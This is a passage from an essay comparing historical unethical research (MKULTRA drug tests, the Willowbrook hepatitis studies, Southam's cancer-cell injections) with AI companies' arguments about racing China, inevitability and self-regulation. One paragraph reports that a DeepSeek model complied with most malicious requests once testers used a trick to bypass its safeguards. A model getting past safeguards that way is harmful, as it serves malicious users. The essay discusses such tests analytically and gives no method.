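Henry Beecher, whose 1966 paper on unethical research helped change the rules, had done such research himself. Harvard Magazine's *Brief life of Henry Knowles Beecher, anesthetist and late-blooming ethicist* describes how he began working with American intelligence agencies in 1951 to find a truth serum. The Army Surgeon General's office paid for it. He tested mescaline and LSD on people who did not know what they were taking and whose names remain unknown. He recommended LSD as a weapon for breaking down prisoners or disabling enemy soldiers.

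Beecher must have known about the ethical problem. He had followed the Nuremberg trials closely, and the Army's chief surgeon in Europe warned him that medical research on mind control violated the Nuremberg Code. In 1952 Beecher told a Navy colleague that moral problems in human experimentation were troubling him. He discussed them with the dean of Harvard Divinity School, but apparently did not discuss them with any of his subjects.

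He also wrote a memorandum about a physician in Geneva who had taken LSD in an experiment, become severely depressed and killed herself three weeks later. He called the case a warning against using subjects prone to depression. Harvard Magazine dates the memorandum after Olson's death. The Senate committee implies that he wrote it earlier, because the committee used it to contradict Gottlieb's testimony that his staff had thought LSD fairly harmless until Olson died. The committee's version seems more likely, since the passage it quotes doesn't mention Olson. If so, the CIA had a written warning before the evening in the cabin, although Gottlieb testified that he could not remember it.

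### Who checked what the enemy was doing

The CIA did check its premise. It commissioned a study of Communist methods from Harold Wolff and Lawrence Hinkle of Cornell, who finished it in April 1956, according to Bryn Mawr College's *Intelligence & Warfare*. They published their findings in a medical journal that August.

Hinkle and Wolff examined people recently released from Communist prisons, some for weeks, including both those who had cooperated and those who had not. *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the State"* (1956) describes a routine that needed no laboratory. The police isolated a prisoner and kept him cold, tired, hungry and uncertain about his fate. After some weeks he badly wanted to talk to somebody, and only the interrogator was available. The interrogator rewarded him for agreeing and punished him for refusing. The tsar's secret police had used many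 of the same techniques. The methods did not work reliably. Of one group of American officers whom the North Koreans pressed to confess, 38 did and 40 did not, and most converts lost their new beliefs within weeks of their release.

Hilden later reviewed every report he could find for *Conditioned Reflex, Drugs and Hypnosis in Communist Interrogations*, an article in the CIA's in-house journal. He concluded that none gave substantial evidence that a drug had played an important part in a confession. Former secret police officials told the investigators that their service had issued no drugs for interrogation as late as 1953. Its medical officers did sometimes give prisoners stimulants to keep them awake for questioning, or sedatives to calm them.

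The premise was partly true. Hilden thought the Soviet and Czechoslovak police had probably experimented with truth drugs, and he stated that the Russians had investigated LSD. A careful officer could reasonably have worried that they would eventually find something, though there was no good evidence that they had. That worry was a reason to watch Soviet laboratories, but it is hard to see how it justified drugging strangers in San Francisco or New York.

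Gottlieb seems to have noticed the gap, because in 1960 he recommended a systematic study of the evidence that hostile services were using such drugs. In 1963 the CIA inspector general told the director that there was "considerable evidence" of rivals being "highly proficient" in the field. In the same report, he recorded that nobody had carried out the study, and recommended it again. By then the program was ten years old. In its first eight years the agency had used disabling drugs in only nine operations, and it still had no effective truth serum or knockout pill.

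The inspector general also recommended ending the tests on unwitting Americans. His report mentioned the subjects' rights, but his deciding argument was the risk of "serious damage to the Agency" if the tests became public. He noted that some testing on foreigners was already taking place and that undercover agents abroad were better placed to do it realistically. Helms fought to keep the tests, writing that the agency had to keep up with enemy capabilities and "maintain an offensive capability." Nobody formally ruled against him, but the tests did not resume.

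The CIA's appeal to enemy progress looks very much like a rationalization for the unwitting tests, because the tests continued for seven years after the agency's own experts, Hinkle and Wolff, had explained the confessions without any new science. One could reply that their explanation covered only the methods already in use and that Soviet research might still have succeeded, but this reply would be stronger if the CIA had done the study Gottlieb asked for.

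### The case for staying ahead of China

China's AI work is much easier to observe than Cold War rivals' drug research was. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues in detail that the need for large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else has always limited dictators' power, and that capable AI could do much of that work. The Chinese Communist Party already uses AI for censorship and for surveillance of ethnic minorities in Xinjiang, and better models would make both cheaper.

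AI also affects military power. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to attack American infrastructure before anyone else had one. Anthropic expects that a government could start using a new capability of this kind within weeks.

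The safety part of the argument matters most here. If Chinese models are just behind American ones, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic therefore wants the United States to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and thinks such a lead would also make safety talks with China more productive. It cites a count in which only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. In a test by the American government's AI standards center, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. That model is old by now, but Anthropic reports a similar pattern in a newer Chinese model.

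Most of the proposed remedies involve computer chips. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. He estimated that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, with production perhaps a hundred times larger. Anthropic also wants to stop Chinese companies from smuggling chips, renting them in other countries, or training their own models on the outputs of American ones (distillation).

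The American government broadly agrees. Three administrations in a row have restricted chip exports to China, and the current one promotes American AI abroad as a strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei endorses Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that a Chinese lead in AI would put the United States and the world in grave danger. He adds that China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies, and concludes that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they are ahead.

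### What the critics dispute

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he objects that the steps between "China has the best model" and "China dominates the world" are missing. A country might lead in mathematics but not in robotics, or lead in September and lose the lead in October. Drones need minerals, factories and trained soldiers as well as software. Chhabra's testimony lends this some support, since he puts China's manufacturing and defense industry at more than twice the size of America's and its shipbuilding capacity at more than 200 times. Chhabra treats this gap as a reason to want better AI, but it also suggests that military power depends on much besides the models.

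Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself. In writing about safety, Amodei worries that people will lose control of AI, but in writing about China he assumes that each government will control its own. If control is uncertain, America might not be able to use the winning AI as a weapon, even if an American company built it. An overwhelming American lead could also cause a war, if Chinese leaders decided to attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the lead became permanent. Anthropic instead expects a large lead to deter aggression. Nobody has good evidence either way, which is a serious gap in a plan that depends on how Beijing reacts.

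Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argue in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that the language of racing may do harm even if there is no race, because people who believe they are in one have reason to skimp on safety and stop cooperating. Anthropic partly agrees about the word "race", warning that it suggests a finish line, whereas the company expects a continuing contest.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, disputes a different step, the claim that slowing down would give away the lead. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and considers this a bigger advantage than being a few months ahead in research. As AI takes over more research, a country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. A country with nine times as much could slow down and still expect to stay ahead.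 Parrack considers ways this could fail, including China pooling its chips while American companies keep theirs separate, or export controls breaking down.

Anthropic cites an estimate that helps Parrack's case. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, is projected to produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If the gap is that wide and still growing, the United States has more room to slow down than a lead measured in months would suggest.

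American companies also race each other. Karpf describes a handful of them competing for customers and investors' money with few restraints, and notes that Anthropic puts its potential market at $30 trillion. Competition with China can't explain why one American company would release a model a month before another. Amodei addresses the race between companies in a separate step of his plan, in which companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. He warns that some forms of this coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

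China's commerce ministry rejected Amodei's essay within two days. The headline *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) sums up its reply. The ministry has an obvious interest in buying chips, but its suspicion is understandable. The essay called for a slowdown and also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. To Beijing, that may look like an offer to slow down once China can no longer catch up.

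### Where the two countries stand

In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, which is consistent with Amodei's upper estimate of 6 to 12 months. By either estimate, China is behind but close enough to be a real competitor.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in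 military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no such agreement in the written statements. None of these reported terms limits how fast either country develops AI or lets one inspect the other's work.

### Why restraint needs assurance

A small example from game theory shows what inspection could change. Two countries, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B.

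| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If country B holds back, country A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Neither country can rely on the other's promise to hold back here, because each would gain by breaking it.

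Winning alone is worth 4 only if the winner gets to enjoy its victory. Suppose the risk of losing control of the system it rushed to build lowers that value to 2.5. If B restrains, A now does better by restraining too, because mutual restraint is worth 3. If B races, A still does better by racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are now both stable, and which one happens depends on what each country expects the other to do.

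Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B restraining. Restraining gives A an average of 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Racing gives 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*. Restraint is better for A when *p* is above two-thirds. A summit speech probably won't make A that confident, but inspectors or reliable monitoring of large data centers might.

The example also lends some support to Anthropic's argument for a lead. If A is far enough ahead that being cheated hurts it less, raising its payoff in that case from 1 to 1.5, A needs to be only a little more than 50% sure that B will restrain itself. But a lead can also make the deal unattractive to the country behind. If mutual restraint would keep B in second place and was worth only 2.4 to it, B would race even if it were certain that A would restrain itself. This is roughly Bauschard's worry, and perhaps the commerce ministry's.

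Much depends on the remaining 2. If racing is dangerous for a lone winner, it is probably also dangerous when both countries race. If that 2 is lowered to 0.5, restraint becomes the best choice whatever the other country does. Someone who holds this view thinks a reckless race is worse than losing to China. Lifland, who would pause at once but resume slowly if China insisted on racing, seems not to go that far. So people who agree about China's intentions can still disagree about what to do, because they disagree about how likely a rushed AI is to escape control.

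*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a fuller model in which several teams each decide how much safety to give up for speed. The danger can grow with the number of teams and with how much they dislike another team winning. It also grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, since a team that knows the race is close has more reason to cut corners. In the two-country example, each country needs to know whether the other is keeping its promises, but it may be safer to learn that without also learning exactly how good the other's models are.

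### Continued work or less review?

The belief that China is a capable rival has much better support than the belief that the Soviets had a working truth drug. Anyone can test the Chinese models that companies have released, and government and independent testers have done so. Chip production also leaves records. When Anthropic publishes its case, critics such as Parrack can use similar figures to argue against it, whereas in 1953 almost nobody outside the CIA knew there was a case to answer. The later steps of the argument are weaker, because it is uncertain whether a Chinese lead of a few months would bring military domination, whether an American lead would make Beijing cooperate, and whether a moderate slowdown would lose the lead.

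Together, the better-supported premises justify continuing to build AI in the United States and keeping advanced chips from China. They might also justify refusing a long halt that China would not join. They don't justify any particular release date, and they give little support to reducing outside review. Anthropic doesn't claim otherwise or recommend weaker oversight. Its warning that close competition discourages safety testing is, if anything, a reason to make testing compulsory, so that no company falls behind its American competitors by testing.

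Review does have drawbacks. An embedded evaluator may cause little delay, but if reviewers held up every new model by two months and China did nothing similar, a six-month lead would be gone after three generations of models, unless greater computing power made up the difference. Reviewers could also leak secrets, though Anthropic attributes China's ability to keep up to smuggled chips, foreign data centers and distillation, and does not mention outside evaluators. A government worried about leaks could require security clearances, as the CIA did for the researchers it paid.

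The people bearing the risk have had some say, but not much. Elected American governments chose the export controls, but no legislature has voted on how much danger is acceptable for the sake of beating China. People in other countries would share the danger without a vote in Washington. Still, the public has had far more say than the man in the bar did. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei also ranks AI companies as the next risk after authoritarian governments, and admits that this is awkward for the head of one to say.

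MKULTRA also shows what can happen when a competitor escapes review. Only two people in the CIA's technical division fully understood the program, and they didn't write down most of what they knew. The inspector general couldn't establish from the files which drugs worked or what they had cost. The Army planned its own tests without hearing about a death that should have made it stop. An outside scientist with access to the records could have told the CIA within a few months that its agents were collecting almost no usable data, and an outside expert on the Soviet police could have told it that the Soviets relied mostly on sleep deprivation.

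## Inevitability: the Willowbrook hepatitis studies and the claim that someone else will build it

Hepatitis spread constantly at Willowbrook State School, an institution on Staten Island for children with intellectual disabilities. From 1956, the pediatrician Saul Krugman and his colleagues deliberately infected some of the new arrivals, arguing that these children would soon have caught the disease anyway. AI developers also argue from inevitability, but they usually mean that the work is inevitable, not the harm. They say that if one company doesn't build very capable AI, another will. This claim is harder to prove than Krugman's because it depends on what other people will choose to do rather than on how a virus spread through crowded wards, but for the same reason the outcome is easier to change.

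### The outbreak and the experiments

New York built Willowbrook for 3,000 children. It held more than 4,000 by 1955 and eventually more than 6,000, according to *The Willowbrook Hepatitis Studies Revisited* (Krugman, 1986). Most residents had severe or profound disabilities, and 60% were not toilet trained. In many dormitories, the beds were so close together that staff had to climb over them to reach a child. The virus spread through feces, so it passed easily between residents in these conditions. In the early 1950s, about 25 of every 1,000 children and 40 of every 1,000 adults developed hepatitis with jaundice each year.

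Krugman and his colleague Robert Ward came to the school as consultants on infectious diseases. They spent 1955 surveying the outbreak with new blood tests that could detect liver trouble in people without jaundice. They found that the visible cases were only a small part of the total.

The following year they began to infect children between three and ten years old. The children lived in a unit apart from the rest of the school, and some swallowed virus taken from other residents' feces. In *Judgment on Willowbrook*, the theologian Paul Ramsey (1970) describes an early experiment in which every child first received gamma globulin, an antibody preparation that protects for some months. The researchers then fed one group a dose strong enough to cause jaundice in about half of those who took it, and later tried twice that dose. *Back to WHAT?* counts more than 700 children in the studies as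 a whole, including almost 100 whom the researchers fed the virus.

Krugman accepted only children whose parents consented, and he excluded wards of the state. At first his team wrote to parents or interviewed them. Later, parents toured the unit in groups of six to eight, asked questions, and had about two weeks to talk to their own doctors. They could withdraw consent at any time. Ramsey, who condemned the research, thought the team had handled consent very well, with one exception.

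The exception came in late 1964, when the school stopped taking new children because it was overcrowded. The director sent parents a form letter saying their child was on a waiting list. But the hepatitis unit had its own space and still needed subjects, so he sent more letters offering places there to parents who would volunteer their child. Some parents got the offer about a week after the refusal. Ramsey accepted that the timing was accidental, but thought these parents were under far more pressure than prisoners tempted with tobacco or parole.

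### Krugman's defense

Krugman gave five reasons for the experiments. He argued that most new children would catch hepatitis anyway, that the disease was mild at their age, and that infection would make them immune. He added that the study unit protected them from dysentery and other infections on the ordinary wards, and that their parents had agreed. The first reason mattered most, because the others could hardly justify giving hepatitis to a child who would otherwise have avoided it. Krugman called infection at Willowbrook "as predictable and inevitable" as respiratory infections in a day care center.

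He had good evidence for this. Better blood tests in the 1970s showed signs of past hepatitis in more than 90% of the residents.

The claims about immunity and mildness had weaker support. In *Evidence for Two Distinctive Clinical Epidemiological and Immunological Types of Infection*, Krugman, Giles and Hammond (1967) reported that 63 patients, 5.5% of the group they had followed, had developed jaundice twice. The school had two hepatitis viruses, now known as A and B, and catching one gave no protection against the other. Krugman thought both were generally mild in the Willowbrook children, but hepatitis B can last for life and destroy the liver. According to Bunk's *The Horrors of Hepatitis Research*, about 30% of infected people under 19 develop the chronic form, compared with 2 to 6% of adults. Some parents who took infected children home found that public schools considered the children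 a risk to other pupils.

*Dangerous Medicine* (Cohen, 2023) explains that in much of the wider American program of hepatitis experiments, researchers did not know which viruses they were transmitting. But children on Willowbrook's ordinary wards were also exposed to both hepatitis A and B, so this ignorance doesn't refute the claim that the children in the studies would have caught hepatitis anyway.

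### What the critics would have changed

Henry Beecher included Willowbrook as Example 16 in his 1966 list of unethical studies, according to *Strangers at the Bedside*. *The Ethics of Human Experiments* (1966) reported that he accepted a doctor trying a new treatment for the patient's sake, but objected to experiments that served society and might harm the subject. Krugman's best answer was that infection was inevitable, so the experiment did the child little extra harm and might prevent a case of dysentery.

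Krugman's critics replied that he was treating the conditions on the wards as fixed. The dispute reached the medical journal *The Lancet* in an exchange collected as *The Willowbrook Letters* (Goldby, Krugman and colleagues, 1971). Stephen Goldby wrote that a pediatrician who finds such conditions has a duty to improve them, not to use them for an experiment. Geoffrey Edsall defended Krugman, arguing that a planned infection under medical care was better for a child than a chance infection without it. Maurice Pappworth pointed out that gamma globulin had already reduced hepatitis at the school by more than 80%. He also used Beecher's account of the admission letters to argue that the parents' consent was invalid.

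According to Ramsey, the school began giving gamma globulin to every new patient in September 1966, and cases with jaundice fell by 80 to 85%. Employees had started to get it routinely before the children did. It gave no lasting immunity, and it may have prevented jaundice more often than infection, which would explain why so many residents later tested positive. But jaundice was part of the harm, and the school could evidently prevent most of it.

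Jaundice was far from certain even without gamma globulin. At Krugman's annual rate of 25 per 1,000, a school of about 4,500 would have had roughly 110 cases. Ramsey puts admissions at 10 to 15 a week, or 520 to 780 a year. Even if every recorded case had been a new arrival, only about 14 to 22% of new arrivals would have developed jaundice, while the experimental dose was strong enough to cause it in half of those who received it. The comparison is rough, since gamma globulin must have protected some of the children who swallowed that dose. But it suggests that "inevitable" overstated the risk of illness, even if it fairly described the risk of infection.

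Ramsey also thought the state could have ended the outbreak. Willowbrook had 18 patient buildings on about 400 acres, so new children could have lived elsewhere while staff cleared the infection one building at a time. The research unit is some evidence for this. If a clean, well-staffed building could keep out dysentery, a similar building where nobody fed children the virus could probably have kept out hepatitis, at least while the children lived there.

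Krugman answered that he had no power over any of this. Efforts to reduce the crowding had failed, and when the director wrote to about 5,000 parents to ask whether they might take their children home, 24 replied and two children left. "Society had created a problem, but it provided no solution," Krugman wrote. As a consultant, he probably could not have changed the conditions that made infection inevitable. But New York's Department of Mental Hygiene, which had approved his proposal in 1956, was responsible for the wards and could have made infection much less likely.

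The argument fails even on Krugman's terms for the children who entered through the unit after the school closed to other admissions in 1964. Children on the waiting list were living elsewhere, and if their parents had refused the offer, they would have stayed away from the infected wards, at least until the school had room again.

### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams (1973) gives a well-known philosophical example of the claim that somebody else will do the work. In *Utilitarianism for and against*, he imagines George, a young chemist with small children, poor health and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the next candidate has no scruples and would push the research harder. It seems to follow that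 George should take the job because he hates the work.

Williams thinks this is the wrong answer, even if everything the colleague says is true. He argues that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that it is absurd to expect someone to give up a conviction he has built his life around just because other people's plans have changed which choice would have the best results.

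Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, is more willing to judge an act by its consequences, and suspects that people who refuse to take part in wrongdoing often leave others worse off. But he also distrusts the colleague's argument, because a hired killer or a torturer could use it equally well, since somebody else will always take the job.

Glover therefore looks for consequences that the argument leaves out. If George refuses, he might find useful research elsewhere that the other candidate might never have looked for. His colleagues may come to think better of weapons work if he accepts, and slightly worse of it if he refuses on principle. Small effects like these can grow, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Glover admits that such consequences won't always be enough to justify refusing. A little-known scientist with a large family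 and no other offers may have a good case for taking the job.

Glover also distinguishes making no difference from making a small one. In his example, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit can say that no villager would notice the one bean he took. Glover concludes that when harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for a share of the total, so each bandit is still responsible for the loss of one lunch.

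### When the replacement is real

George's colleague's argument relies on two claims, that somebody else will take the job and that this person will do at least as much harm. Suppose the replacement would do 10% more harm than George. Accepting the job then lowers the expected harm only if the chance that somebody else fills the post is above 1/1.1, or about 91%. If the chance is 80%, refusing leaves the expected harm at 0.8 × 1.1, or 88% of what George would have caused. Real replacements are often only partial, because the post stays empty for a few months or goes to a less skilled chemist, who presumably makes less effective weapons.

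Williams sets aside the effect of George's example on other people because George isn't in a public enough position, but the head of a leading AI company is. Even an ordinary employee may have some influence. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety and now runs the AI Futures Project. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that current employees have since invited him to speak about his research. He describes people at the companies asking each other, "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?" His departure didn't stop OpenAI, but it had some effect.

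The argument has a different problem when several developers use it about each other. Suppose there are four laboratories, and each says the other three would carry on without it. All four may be right. But if they all stopped together, nobody would be left to do the work, so each has shown only that stopping alone achieves little.

### Amodei on stopping and slowing

In his November essay, Dario Amodei recalls once facing a question like George's, which was whether to work in AI at all, given its dangers. He decided that because many groups could build powerful AI, how they built it mattered a great deal, and that a careful company could leave the world safer than it would be without that company. This is close to the older chemist's advice, with the important difference that Amodei wants the technology to exist. In the September essay, he adds that declining to build AI might leave it to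 authoritarian powers.

Inevitability is only part of why he calls stopping "infeasible and undesirable". He would apparently object even if every country agreed to stop tomorrow, because of AI's benefits. He also thinks people can change the pace. He dismisses the calls for a pause made in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

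Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field," which counts against the idea that Anthropic is replaceable. If Anthropic's presence speeds up its rivals, its absence would presumably slow them down a little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that the company is racing for the lead so that it can set a good example, and thereby makes others race too. Amodei replies to such criticism with evidence from recruiting. He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. He may well be right, but a company that influences its rivals' safety practices that much probably also affects their speed to some extent.

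Within a day of his September essay, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed with him, according to Martin in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety concerns would delay his company's stock market listing. Anthropic went ahead with its own listing in November.

Martin sees a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if a technology is possible, somebody will sooner or later invent it. He also thinks the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, like the two countries in the earlier example. These diagnoses differ on whether an agreement between companies is worth seeking, since a fatalist would consider it pointless but companies in a prisoner's dilemma need one. The executives quickly agreed with the essay, which fits the prisoner's dilemma better, though agreeing with an essay commits them to little.

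Karpf rejects the fatalism: "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." He argues that technology follows money and that regulation changes where the money is. Financial incentives currently favor speed. Mills cites a forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over the next five years, and investors will want that money back. AI stocks fell in the days after the executives' statements in September. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced that it had delayed its next model. One morning's trading proves very little, but it is a counterexample to the idea that investors punish any company that slows down.

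### How six weeks became two or three days

The delay of at least six weeks moved that model's pretraining from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the security work was meant to protect the model weights. A thief could copy these numbers, which make up a trained model. No security incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close.

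Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled how much a 42-day delay in training would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland reports a median of 2 to 3 days, roughly 5 to 7% of the training delay, though the team thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Lifland's explanation is that Anthropic continued its research, not that rivals filled the gap. Its staff and existing models can spend the six weeks finding better methods for the January run. The estimate therefore reflects how little Anthropic stopped more than how easily others could replace it. It also doesn't capture the delay's full effect, because better security and alignment could make the next model safer even if it arrives on almost the same date.

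Anthropic's other new measure is shorter but would probably do more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Lifland expects that applying this rule throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait recurs with every model, so its effects accumulate. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wants an extra year or two, and even the 60-day wait would add only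 about a third of a year.

If a company stopped all its research, its lead over the next company would instead limit how long it could delay the first dangerous system. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead and nobody else changes speed. If it stopped for six weeks, the system could arrive up to six weeks later. If it stopped for a year, the delay would be three months at most, because a rival would have built the system by then. Amodei's estimates of the leads give the following upper limits for a complete stop of one year.

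| Who stops for a year | Longest delay to the first dangerous system |
|---|---|
| One leading American company | A few months |
| All the American companies | 6 to 12 months |
| All the American and Chinese companies | One year |

The true delays could be shorter if the remaining developers hurried to exploit the opening, or longer because those developers would have less to copy and less reason to rush. Either way, a company acting alone can't gain the year or two of delay that Amodei wants. The American companies together might gain part of that time. The many years that Lifland wants would also require China's agreement.

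### When inevitability supports a common rule

George's imaginary laboratory worked on weapons that most countries have since renounced. The United States gave up its biological weapons program in 1969 without waiting for a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975, after lobbying by scientists such as the biologist Matthew Meselson. He recalls his efforts in Digital Watch's *Fireside chat with Dr Matthew Meselson*. Anyone who said in 1969 that somebody would keep building these weapons would have been right, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly expanded its program. The treaty had no inspectors to detect this.

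Inspections don't guarantee compliance either. The separate treaty on chemical weapons provides for them, but in an interview summarized in CISSM's *The Unravelling of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Milton Leitenberg argues that Russia openly disregards the treaty and works to undermine the inspecting organization. Still, such violations seem a poor reason for the other countries to have kept their laboratories open. AI will be harder to restrain than biological weapons were, because armies had limited use for germs and nobody expected to earn trillions of dollars from them.

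Medical researchers also gave up the kind of experiment that Krugman ran. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* reports no known studies that deliberately gave children a disease-causing infection since the 1950s and 1960s. The few recent studies in children have used weakened vaccine strains.

Someone who believes a kind of work is dangerous, and continues only because others would do it anyway, should want a rule that stops the others too. Outsiders can use this to test the argument. If a company says it can't slow down because of its rivals, and then lobbies against limits that would bind them all, the rivals were not its real reason. Judging by his public statements, Amodei passes this test on pacing. He is asking for a law that would bind Anthropic along with everyone else, with an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days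 instead of the 14 days the company is trying alone.

A common rule does little good if nobody can detect cheating, and it can do harm if the one party that refuses to join is also the most dangerous. Those are serious objections to a treaty with China, but much weaker ones to a rule for American companies, which all answer to the same government. When one of those companies says the others would carry on without it, its position is a lot like Krugman's at Willowbrook. He couldn't empty the wards, but New York could have tried much harder to empty them, and Congress could slow all the American companies at once.

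Until there is such a rule, a developer can use inevitability to justify continuing only if others would quickly replace it and be at least as dangerous. Anthropic may meet that condition, since its nearest rivals are only months behind and it may well be more careful than they are. But its rivals can't all use the same defense, because they can't all be more careful than whoever would replace them.

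## Expert self-governance: the cancer-cell injections and AI companies' own safety rules

The argument for expert self-governance is that the people who do the work should write the common rules for competitors and judge whether each one follows them, because they understand the dangers best. Chester Southam, a cancer researcher at the Sloan-Kettering Institute in New York, acted on that belief in 1963, when he arranged for hospital patients to be injected with live cancer cells without knowing what the injections contained. AI companies now write their own safety rules, test their own models and decide whether the results are good enough. They are far more open about this than Southam was, and some say they would rather not make the final decision themselves.

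### The injections in Brooklyn

In the 1950s, Southam injected live cancer cells into cancer patients and healthy inmates of the Ohio Penitentiary to study how the body defends itself against the disease. Time's *Medicine* describes 53 convicts waiting on benches in the prison's recreation hall to be called. Southam numbed a patch of a man's forearm, marked it with a tattooed blue dot, and injected a fluid containing millions of cells. The healthy men's bodies destroyed the cells within weeks, but the cancer patients' bodies took longer. To find out whether the delay was caused by cancer itself or by serious illness in general, Southam needed patients who were weak from other diseases.

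Southam found them at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn. According to LitCharts' guide to Rebecca Skloot's *The Immortal Life of Henrietta Lacks*, he agreed with the hospital's director of medicine, Emmanuel Mandel, in July 1963 to inject 22 patients. Nineteen did not have cancer, and the three who did were included for comparison.

Staff told the patients that the injection would test their resistance to disease, and that a lump would form and then go away. They followed Mandel's instructions not to mention cancer cells. Southam said the cells posed no real danger, so the word "cancer" would frighten people needlessly. According to LitCharts' summary, Skloot says Southam withheld information to keep people from refusing. The two explanations overlap, because a frightened patient would probably have refused. If hearing the word "cancer" would have changed the patients' answers,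 they had not agreed to what the doctors did to them.

Three young doctors at the hospital, Avir Kagan, David Leichter and Perry Fersko, refused to give the injections. They objected that the patients would not know what they were getting, and that some could not consent. Other staff gave the injections, and the three resigned that August.

The hospital then investigated itself through a committee of its own doctors, which backed the research, and the board agreed. William Hyman, a lawyer on the board, asked to see the patients' records, and the hospital refused. He sued, and in 1965 the state's highest court ruled that a director was entitled to see them. The Public Health Service and the American Cancer Society had paid for the research. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that the case also caused concern and debate among federal health officials.

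New York's Board of Regents, which had authority over medical licenses, was the only body that punished anyone. It found Southam and Mandel guilty of unprofessional conduct and of fraud and deceit. It suspended their licenses for a year but stayed the suspensions and put both on probation, so they could keep practicing. The Regents criticized doctors who treated consent as an "empty formality" whenever they thought a procedure was harmless. The Regents held that a patient could refuse to take part for any reason, "intelligent or otherwise, well-informed or prejudiced".

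Southam's colleagues seem to have taken a milder view. According to Gizmodo, the American Association for Cancer Research elected him vice president in 1967, soon after his punishment ended. He became its president the following year.

Southam was largely right about the science. The patients without cancer rejected the cells about as fast as healthy people did, which suggested that cancer itself caused the delay seen in cancer patients, and none of them is known to have developed cancer from the injections. But "no real danger" was an overstatement. In some of his earlier cancer patients, the growths came back after surgeons had removed them, and in one the cells spread to the lymph nodes. When a journalist asked why he hadn't injected himself, Southam replied that skilled cancer researchers were scarce and that it "seemed stupid to take even the little risk". He therefore considered a small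 risk too large for himself but acceptable for the patients. His knowledge of immunology helped him estimate that risk but gave him no special authority to decide whose safety mattered more.

### Beecher's list and Beecher's remedy

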